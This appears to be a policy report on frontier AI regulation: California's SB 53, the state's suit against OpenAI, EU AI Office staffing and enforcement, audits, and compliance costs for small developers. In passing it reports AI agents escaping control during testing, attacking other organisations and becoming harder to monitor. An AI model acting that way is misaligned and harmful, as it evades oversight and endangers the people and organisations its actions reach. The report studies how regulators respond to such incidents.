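There appears to be no public record of a fine under SB 53 or of a lawsuit based directly on it. The state has acted against AI developers in other ways. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme and investigating xAI, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), although that investigation concerned sexualised images, not catastrophic risk. In September he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity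 incidents involving OpenAI's models.

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

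The general laws offer the state remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 allows fines when a developer breaks its framework or makes a false statement, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta wants court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each as one violation, the fines would come to about $200,000 per defendant. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would affect the company far more.

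The Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case. Some private plaintiffs can sue under the law, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's fines. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that became public after the attack.

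The most serious AI incident in California since SB 53 took effect has led to a major lawsuit, but both of the state's claims rest on laws that long predate frontier AI. This is evidence against the expectation that SB 53 would be the main tool for such cases. The law can still be useful, because disclosures can help a prosecutor who sues on other grounds.

### Evidence now, rules later

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 mainly as a way to learn. They describe an "evidence dilemma": if governments regulate AI too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, society is exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to check what they claim. Legislators can then write better rules. The report says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and wants California to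 strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this defence. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both a framework and a safety report to compare with it. OpenAI had to explain its interpretation in public, and legislators drafting the next law now know that "High" can mean something different to the company than to its readers. Many developers published such documents before SB 53, but the law now penalises large developers that stop.

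The evidence on incident reporting is less impressive so far. The figure of 80 losses of control came from what OpenAI told the Attorney General. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI had reported any of them under SB 53, because those reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. If the state needs subpoenas to find out what happened, the reporting duty is too narrow to supply the evidence that later rules are meant to be based on. Widening the definition of an incident, roughly as OpenAI proposed, would be an easy fix.

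Critics' more basic objection is that SB 53 does not require a developer's safety plan to be adequate, and better reporting would not fix that. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, requiring developers only to adopt a plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and change it as needed. A developer could set its highest capability tier at "can destroy a city without human help", find that no model reaches it, and release everything with ordinary safeguards. It would seem to comply as long as its plan covered all ten subjects and it followed the plan.

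Ziosi and colleagues could reply that such a framework would embarrass the company and prompt the legislature to act. That is plausible for a famous developer with corporate customers, but less so for one that answers to a single owner or gives its models away. The reply also assumes that small failures will come before serious harm and give the legislature time to act. The Hugging Face attack was one such failure, and it has already led to proposals for stricter law.

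A legislature that wanted frameworks to be adequate as well as honest would have to let someone outside the company reject them. The FRONTIER Act would do this for the largest developers by having a licensed organisation assess whether their precautions are good enough. The assessor would need a standard, and the frameworks that developers have published under SB 53 are probably the best starting point for one. For instance, the legislature could require every developer to take the precautions that most of these frameworks already promise, so that no developer could later drop them by revising its own framework.

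## What each kind of rule demands of the supervisor

A law that lets someone outside a company reject its safety framework requires reviewers who can tell a good framework from a bad one. Few governments employ many such people. The number a government needs depends on the kind of rule it enforces and how many developers the rule covers.

### The work behind each rule

A supervisor has to find out which developers the law covers, read what they file, repeat some of their tests, inspect how they work, and act when they break the rules.

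| Task | Compute cap | Publish-and-follow law | Detailed evaluation duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding who is covered | Hard, because anyone breaking the cap will hide the training run | Fairly easy, from compute reports and company accounts | The same, plus looking for dangerous models below the threshold |
| Reading filings | Compute totals | Frameworks and incident reports | Full risk assessments with test results |
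| Repeating tests | None | None required | At least a sample |
| Inspecting practice | Data centres and chip records | Whether the developer does what its framework promises | Whether its precautions are good enough |
| Enforcing | Stop the run while it is under way | Show that the developer broke its own promise | Show that it misjudged the risk |

A supervisor could enforce a cap without testing any models, but it would need investigators who can trace chips and electricity use. Governments already employ people with similar skills in their customs and tax offices. To enforce evaluation duties, the supervisor would need people who could have run the evaluations themselves, because a developer accused of underrating a risk will defend itself with its own experts.

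Publish-and-follow laws require the least from the state. Illinois' SB 315 even makes covered developers easier to find by requiring them to file a yearly statement of their identity and ownership from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, could probably do its job under SB 53 without AI researchers, but it would struggle without them to notice when a report left out the worst part of an incident.

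### How many people a review takes

A rough estimate of the work in reviewing models is:

Hours a year = developers × releases a year × risk areas × hours per assessment

Suppose that ten developers each release four models a year, and that the supervisor spends 200 hours on each of five risk areas for every model. That comes to 10 × 4 × 5 × 200 = 40,000 hours a year. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the supervisor needs 25 people. With thirty developers, it would need 75.

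Two hundred hours is a modest allowance. One person would work about 160 hours over the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests as a minimum for testing most risks.

Lowering a threshold brings more developers under the rules without giving the supervisor more staff, so each review becomes shallower. The table shows how this would affect a team of 38 people, roughly the size of the EU's AI safety unit, if they only assessed models.

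| Developers covered | Assessments a year | Staff needed at 200 hours each | Hours per assessment with 38 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 12.5 | 608 |
| 10 | 200 | 25 | 304 |
| 30 | 600 | 75 | 101 |

Checking compute reports is far less work. At ten hours per release, one person could check all 120 releases from thirty developers in nine months.

Kumar and Manning expected about 15 new models a year above a threshold that moves with the frontier. By the same arithmetic, reviewing them would take about 15,000 hours a year, or the work of between nine and ten people. If a fixed threshold brought in 60 new models a year, reviewing them would occupy the whole team of 38.

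The formula leaves out inspection of the company itself. ARI wants a dedicated team to examine each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Three inspectors for each of ten developers would add 30 people, more than the model reviews require.

A supervisor can also save work by repeating only a random sample of assessments. If it repeated one in five, it would need 15 people instead of 75 to cover thirty developers, and no developer would know in advance which assessments the supervisor would choose. This works only if a developer caught skimping on an assessment loses much more than it saved.

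### How many people there are

The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a tportal article relaying Politico, puts the safety team at 37. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

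Even if all 72 people in both teams only assessed models, they would fall just short of the 75 needed for thirty developers. They have plenty of other work. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the Office. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Office has also shared enforcement of that ban with national authorities since 2 December.

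The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes them as part of an ongoing expansion, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Outsiders have asked for more. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance teams. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

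Higher pay alone would not fill these posts quickly. Transformer reported that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The safety team had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

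Britain's AI Security Institute has found it easier to hire than the EU's AI Office has. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It started with £100m, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5m. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

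But the British institute has no AI law to enforce, so it depends on developers' cooperation. CAISI, its American counterpart, does too, because it can test a model but can't order a developer to change it. Congress set aside up to $10m in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. The EU has the strongest legal powers of the three. Its Commission can demand access to a model. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) summarises a regulation adopted on 20 July 2026 that sets out how, including access through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model.

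### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, interview their staff and order changes. It can also remove a model from the European market and fine developers up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

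The European Commission has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels help a small office find out where to look with little effort. The Commission also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on testing.

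So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that by November all the leading developers had answered the Commission's August requests about safety, and that it was still analysing the replies. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks on other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

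Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission was asking these questions because it still lacked the full picture, even though the companies had filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A supervisor can't learn from filings what the developer has failed to notice, so it would have to inspect how the developer monitors its models.

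The law may also be a problem, and more staff wouldn't solve it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, The New York Times found the law unclear on this because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Code of Practice does cover that stage, but companies don't have to sign it.

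By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model or announced a formal investigation into one. In November Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step. Voss had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In an open letter, three campaign groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on to model evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

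The Commission can reasonably answer that information requests normally come first, and that such a small office would be foolish to start with a case it might lose. But the open letter also points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, which written questions alone cannot do.

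The Commission's other August requests were about missing summaries of training data, which anyone can spot without the expertise needed to judge a safety plan. One round of requests proves little, but it is what one would expect from an agency short of experts. The agency's workload will also grow in August 2027, when most models on the market before August 2025 have to comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

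### Hiring private auditors instead

Governments can let private auditors do some of this work. Starting on 1 January 2028, yearly audits in Illinois will check whether developers follow their safety frameworks. Developers must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency.

ARI would eventually let private verifiers make this kind of check, but only in areas where the regulator had certified that there were enough good ones. It would never let the government delegate the judgement of whether a framework is good enough. ARI expects that the government can keep enough expertise to judge frameworks, but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously.

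Audits also vary in how much they can establish. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A yearly audit is therefore better suited to a company's security and internal decision-making than to its latest model.

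The usual worry about private audits is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports serious failings may lose the client and struggle to replace it, since there are perhaps ten frontier developers. The company can also look for a more lenient auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee company auditors.

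ARI would put the developers' fees into a regulator-run fund that would pay the verifiers. A verifier that developers choose would still have a reason to please them, so in ARI's final phase each developer would have two verifiers for each risk area, one it chooses and one the government assigns. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. In such a small market, a strict cap would leave little competition. Suppose ten developers each buy one audit a year at the same price, and the cap is 20%. A verifier with no other business needs at least five clients, so there is room for only two verifiers. If each developer had to buy two audits, there would be room for four.

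Pollution regulation provides good evidence that assigning auditors helps. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were often higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

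Rechecking requires someone who can repeat the measurement, and a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is much harder to measure again than emissions from a chimney. A government that assigned auditors but could not check their work would be copying only part of the experiment.

AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have had AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. This would help expose bad auditors, but the audited company could still be paying them. SB 813, introduced in California the same year, would in its original form have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification without the state paying for it, but it would also make a certificate from a lenient body more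 valuable. ARI rejects any such protection for developers but might allow private verifiers limited protection while the government examines the same risks itself.

In September 2026 Anthropic voluntarily committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, ANI reported. These evaluators could see failures that never appear in a developer's filings, which is the gap Virkkunen complained about. But the company can withdraw their access unless a law or contract prevents it.

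The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still help auditors gain experience before Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028.

### Building skill while the rules are still simple

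A government with few experts has good reason to prefer blunt rules. It can enforce a compute threshold or a filing deadline with the staff it has, and developers know that it can. A detailed duty that nobody can check mainly produces paperwork, and it may make the public feel safer than it should. Experience in banking also gives little support for simply hiring more supervisors, since Britain had far more of them than before and they still missed the financial crisis.

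Even a blunt rule needs somebody to notice when it stops working. A regulator that only counts the operations used in training can't tell when a model below the threshold has become as dangerous as those above it, and has little basis for choosing a new one. If it never tests models, it also has no interesting work to offer the researchers it would need to hire.

ARI proposes that the government permanently conduct a share of the examinations in every risk area, even if private verifiers become good at the job. This would keep government staff up to date and let them check the verifiers' results. Britain built up its testing skill without an AI law. This approach avoids enforcing rules before anyone understands them, but a developer that cooperates voluntarily can stop when it dislikes the findings.

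Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement of the AI Act, suggests a more practical compromise. She told Soares that the AI Office should focus its few staff on the small number of companies with the most capable models, and start before a major incident. With five developers instead of thirty, the 38 people in the earlier example could spend six times as long on each assessment. The other developers would still file their compute figures and incident reports, and the regulator could test a few of their models each year to find out what its threshold was missing.

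## Fixed compliance costs and exemptions for smaller developers

Detailed rules create work for developers as well as the supervisor, and much of that work costs about the same whatever the developer's size. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen takes the same experts whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose a set of duties costs every developer $5m a year.

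| Annual revenue | $5m as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50m | 10% |
| $500m | 1% |
| $50bn | 0.01% |

Fixed compliance costs also add proportionally more to the cost of smaller training runs. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7m in computing, so $5m of compliance would add about 70% to that cost, compared with 7% for a run of 10^26.

Under Anthropic's June framework, a covered developer would publish a risk report every six months, certify each year that it had followed its safety framework, and engage at least one independent evaluator. It would also run a security programme for its whole development environment and regularly have testers try to break into its systems. Hardly any of this would cost less for a developer with few customers.

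A hypothetical budget shows how the total could reach $5m. If three people spend 20 business days testing a model for each of four risks, the work takes 240 person-days and costs $480,000 at $2,000 a day. Testing two models a year would cost $960,000, and outside evaluators might charge another $250,000 per model. Eight permanent security and reporting staff, at $440,000 each, would add $3.5m. A developer that released one model a year instead of two would save only about 15%.

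### What the estimates cover

The best-known official estimates of compliance costs are in the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and assume that an average system costs about €170,000. The Commission expected the supplier to pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have compliance verified, which together is 5% to 9% of the system's cost. The business using the system would pay €5,000 to €8,000 a year for staff time spent on human oversight.

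Those figures leave out the largest fixed cost. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling their own work. A study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it €71,400 a year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a small business with €10m in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, which is roughly the upper set-up figure plus a year's maintenance. CEPS objected that many companies already have a quality management system. The cost therefore depends heavily on the procedures a company already has.

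Little of this applies to frontier models. The Commission's impact assessment did not estimate the cost of duties for general-purpose models, because the European Parliament and the member states added those duties during negotiations, after the Commission had made its proposal. California's legislative fiscal analyses estimate what a bill will cost the state, not what it will cost developers. There appears to be no good public estimate of what a developer spends to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's systemic-risk rules. One would be hard to make, because large developers tested their models and wrote safety frameworks before any law required it. A new law costs them only what it adds to that work, while a newcomer may have to pay for everything the law requires.

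There is better evidence from banking that compliance costs small firms proportionally more. *Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found in a survey of American community banks that compliance made up almost 9% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100m of assets, but about 3% at banks with between $1bn and $10bn. The banks reported their own costs, and small banks that dislike regulation may overstate them, though they would have to exaggerate a lot to produce a threefold difference.

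### Exempting small firms or helping them

SB 53 requires frontier developers with revenue of $500m or less to file only basic reports on models and incidents, and doesn't fine them. If the full duties, which apply only to developers with higher revenue, cost $5m, no company would pay more than 1% of its revenue for them.

The EU has no such exemption from its systemic-risk duties. A startup whose model passes 10^25 operations owes the same duties as Google. The Code of Practice says that smaller companies should have simplified ways to comply and invites them to ask the AI Office for support, for instance with outside evaluation. But the AI Office is itself short of evaluators, so a startup can't rely on that help when planning its budget.

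The EU's maximum fine for these developers, the higher of €15m and 3% of turnover, is also harsher for small firms. It comes to 30% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €50m and 3% for one with €50bn. For most other breaches of the Act, small companies face whichever amount is lower. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to demand the maximum from a small company, but investors may still worry about it. Anthropic's framework would instead scale penalties with global revenue.

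### A jump in cost at the line

A company's compliance costs jump when it outgrows an exemption. If the duties again cost $5m, a company that keeps a fifth of each extra dollar of revenue as profit needs another $25m of revenue to make up for crossing SB 53's threshold. It would make more profit with revenue of $499m than with revenue anywhere between the threshold and about $524m.

Companies respond to such thresholds. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that the number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. An AI company that doubles its revenue every year has little reason to limit its growth to stay under $525m, since it will soon be far above that. The jump in compliance costs matters more to an established, slow-growing company, which might decide that training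 a frontier model isn't worth the added cost.

A revenue threshold can also take effect too late when a company grows fast. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grew from $200m in 2026 to $2bn in 2027 would have only the lighter duties until January 2028. By then, it could have sold a dangerous model to millions of people for a year. A developer that gives its models away may never reach the threshold, however dangerous the models are.

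Legislators can make the jump smaller by phasing in the duties, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers do to some extent. They could also require testing of small developers' models without charging those developers the full cost. For example, if a government agency tested every frontier model and charged developers 0.05% of their revenue, a company with $50m in revenue would pay $25,000. A company with $50bn would pay $25m, enough to cover $5m of testing at each of five small companies.

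### Would Anthropic's draft bill reach startups?

The burden on startups became a public dispute in October 2026, after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He objected to the draft's compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

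David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He said smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more advanced systems, an expense that richer laboratories could absorb more easily.

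Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. He is probably also right about the gap, since Epoch AI's estimate of Grok-3's training compute was already nearly half of 10^27 operations in early 2025. But his conclusion about startups depends on whether compute is the only test.

Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that exceed a training compute threshold and also have more than $500m in AI revenue or $1bn in AI research spending. The revenue figure rises with inflation, so rising prices alone wouldn't bring more companies under the rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, published when the framework came out, described the test as capturing a small number of developers. A startup with $50m in revenue and $100m in research spending would be exempt even if it trained a model using 10^27 operations.

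The draft bill probably has the same revenue and spending test as the framework. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, and the law firm Baker Botts also describes the bill as putting the framework into practice. But Baker Botts mentions the test only when describing the framework, and neither it nor Cimino quotes the bill's definition of a covered developer. Critics collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* also found the draft weaker than the framework in several places, so the two may not match on this test. The reports of Sacks's remarks don't mention a revenue or spending test.

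If the test is in the bill, Sacks is wrong about most startups. The exceptions would be startups that have raised enough to spend over $1bn a year on research, and few people would call those small. His claim would be more accurate for large software companies far from the frontier. A company with $500m of AI revenue can easily afford a $7m training run, and more companies will reach that revenue as they add AI to their products. His phrase "most of Silicon Valley" could then be true of the big employers, but not of the startups he says he is worried about. If the bill has only the compute test, he is right, because one fairly cheap training run could bring a startup under the full rules.

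The threshold may also be hard to raise later. The framework provides for yearly reviews, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the draft has almost no provision for rulemaking, the process by which agencies fill in and update a law's details. If agencies can't change the law's scope this way, a threshold of 10^25 could stay in force long after training runs of that size had become routine. This would support Sacks's use of "eventually" in his complaint.

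Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the point about startups directly. CNA reports that a spokesperson told Reuters only that the power to block deployments concerned "the most powerful models". Cimino's statement addressed what he saw as the four main criticisms, which didn't include the effect on startups. The rewrite that Stanciuc describes doesn't cover it either. Anthropic could have settled the matter quickly by publishing the definition of a covered developer with an example or two.

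The two sides had been arguing about this for a year. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means getting rules written to suit itself, and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. By then Anthropic had proposed exempting smaller developers, and in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* it asked startups where to draw the line. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since venture capitalists make money from startups and a leading developer can gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

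### How small American banks can choose a simpler rule

Besides exemptions, which let small firms do less, American bank regulation lets a small bank avoid the detailed rule by meeting a stricter simple one. A 2018 statute required regulators to create a community bank leverage ratio of between 8% and 10%. A bank that chooses this option and stays above the ratio doesn't have to calculate risk-weighted capital ratios, and counts as well capitalised.

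The regulators first set the ratio at 9%, lowered it temporarily during the pandemic, and restored it in 2022. In November 2025 they proposed cutting it to 8%, the lowest the statute allows.

Suppose a bank has $1bn of assets with an average risk weight of 70%. To count as well capitalised under the detailed rules, it needs total capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets, or $70m, and an ordinary leverage ratio of 5%, which takes $50m. Under the simple option, it needs $90m if the required leverage ratio is 9%, or $80m if it is 8%. The simple option therefore requires $10m to $20m more capital.

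To qualify for the simple leverage ratio, a bank must have less than $10bn of assets. It must also have few trading assets and limited off-balance-sheet commitments, because a leverage ratio is worst at measuring those. Banks that stop qualifying have had two quarters to return to the detailed rules, which makes the change less abrupt.

About 1,600 banks were using the option by 2025, fewer than half of those eligible. A bank that already has software to calculate risk weights saves little by switching, and some banks would rather lend the extra capital than hold it. The banks that stayed with the detailed rules are still regulated, so low take-up isn't a failure. But it suggests that regulators have to set the terms of a simple option carefully if they want many firms to use it.

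### What a small AI developer could choose

In AI, the simple option would have to be a fixed set of strict precautions that the developer takes with every model, on the assumption that the model is dangerous. No single number could do what the 9% ratio does. A lower compute limit wouldn't work, because a small model can be dangerous, and a developer below the existing thresholds is already free of the duties.

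| | Community bank | Small AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Must have** | Less than $10bn of assets, and little trading or off-balance-sheet business | Revenue below a set figure, and no downloadable models or models trained on biological data |
| **Accepts** | A higher leverage ratio | Verified customers, standard filters on dangerous requests, a fixed security standard and tight limits on what agents can reach |
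| **Skips** | Risk-weighted calculations | Writing its own capability tiers and running most of the evaluations |
| **If it stops qualifying** | Has a few months to change over | The same |

The developer would still report incidents, and the regulator would test a sample of these models to check whether the precautions were strong enough.

Such a package could cost less than full evaluations but make the product less attractive. Suppose it costs $1m a year and drives away customers worth 3% of revenue. A developer with $50m in revenue would lose $2.5m, half the $5m cost of the detailed duties. One with $300m would lose $10m, so it would save money by following the detailed duties instead. The two options cost the same at about $133m in revenue, so most companies larger than that would choose the detailed duties even without a size limit.

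The comparison with banks is weakest for unexpected failures. Extra capital absorbs a bank's losses whatever caused them, but filters and customer checks stop only the kinds of misuse their designers thought of. Isolating AI agents from outside systems is closer to a general protection, though the Hugging Face attack began in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated.

Developers of downloadable models couldn't use this option, because they can't check who their users are or keep the filters in place after release. Many small developers publish downloadable models. For them, the cheapest workable arrangement is probably a standard government test before release, paid for by a levy on the whole industry.
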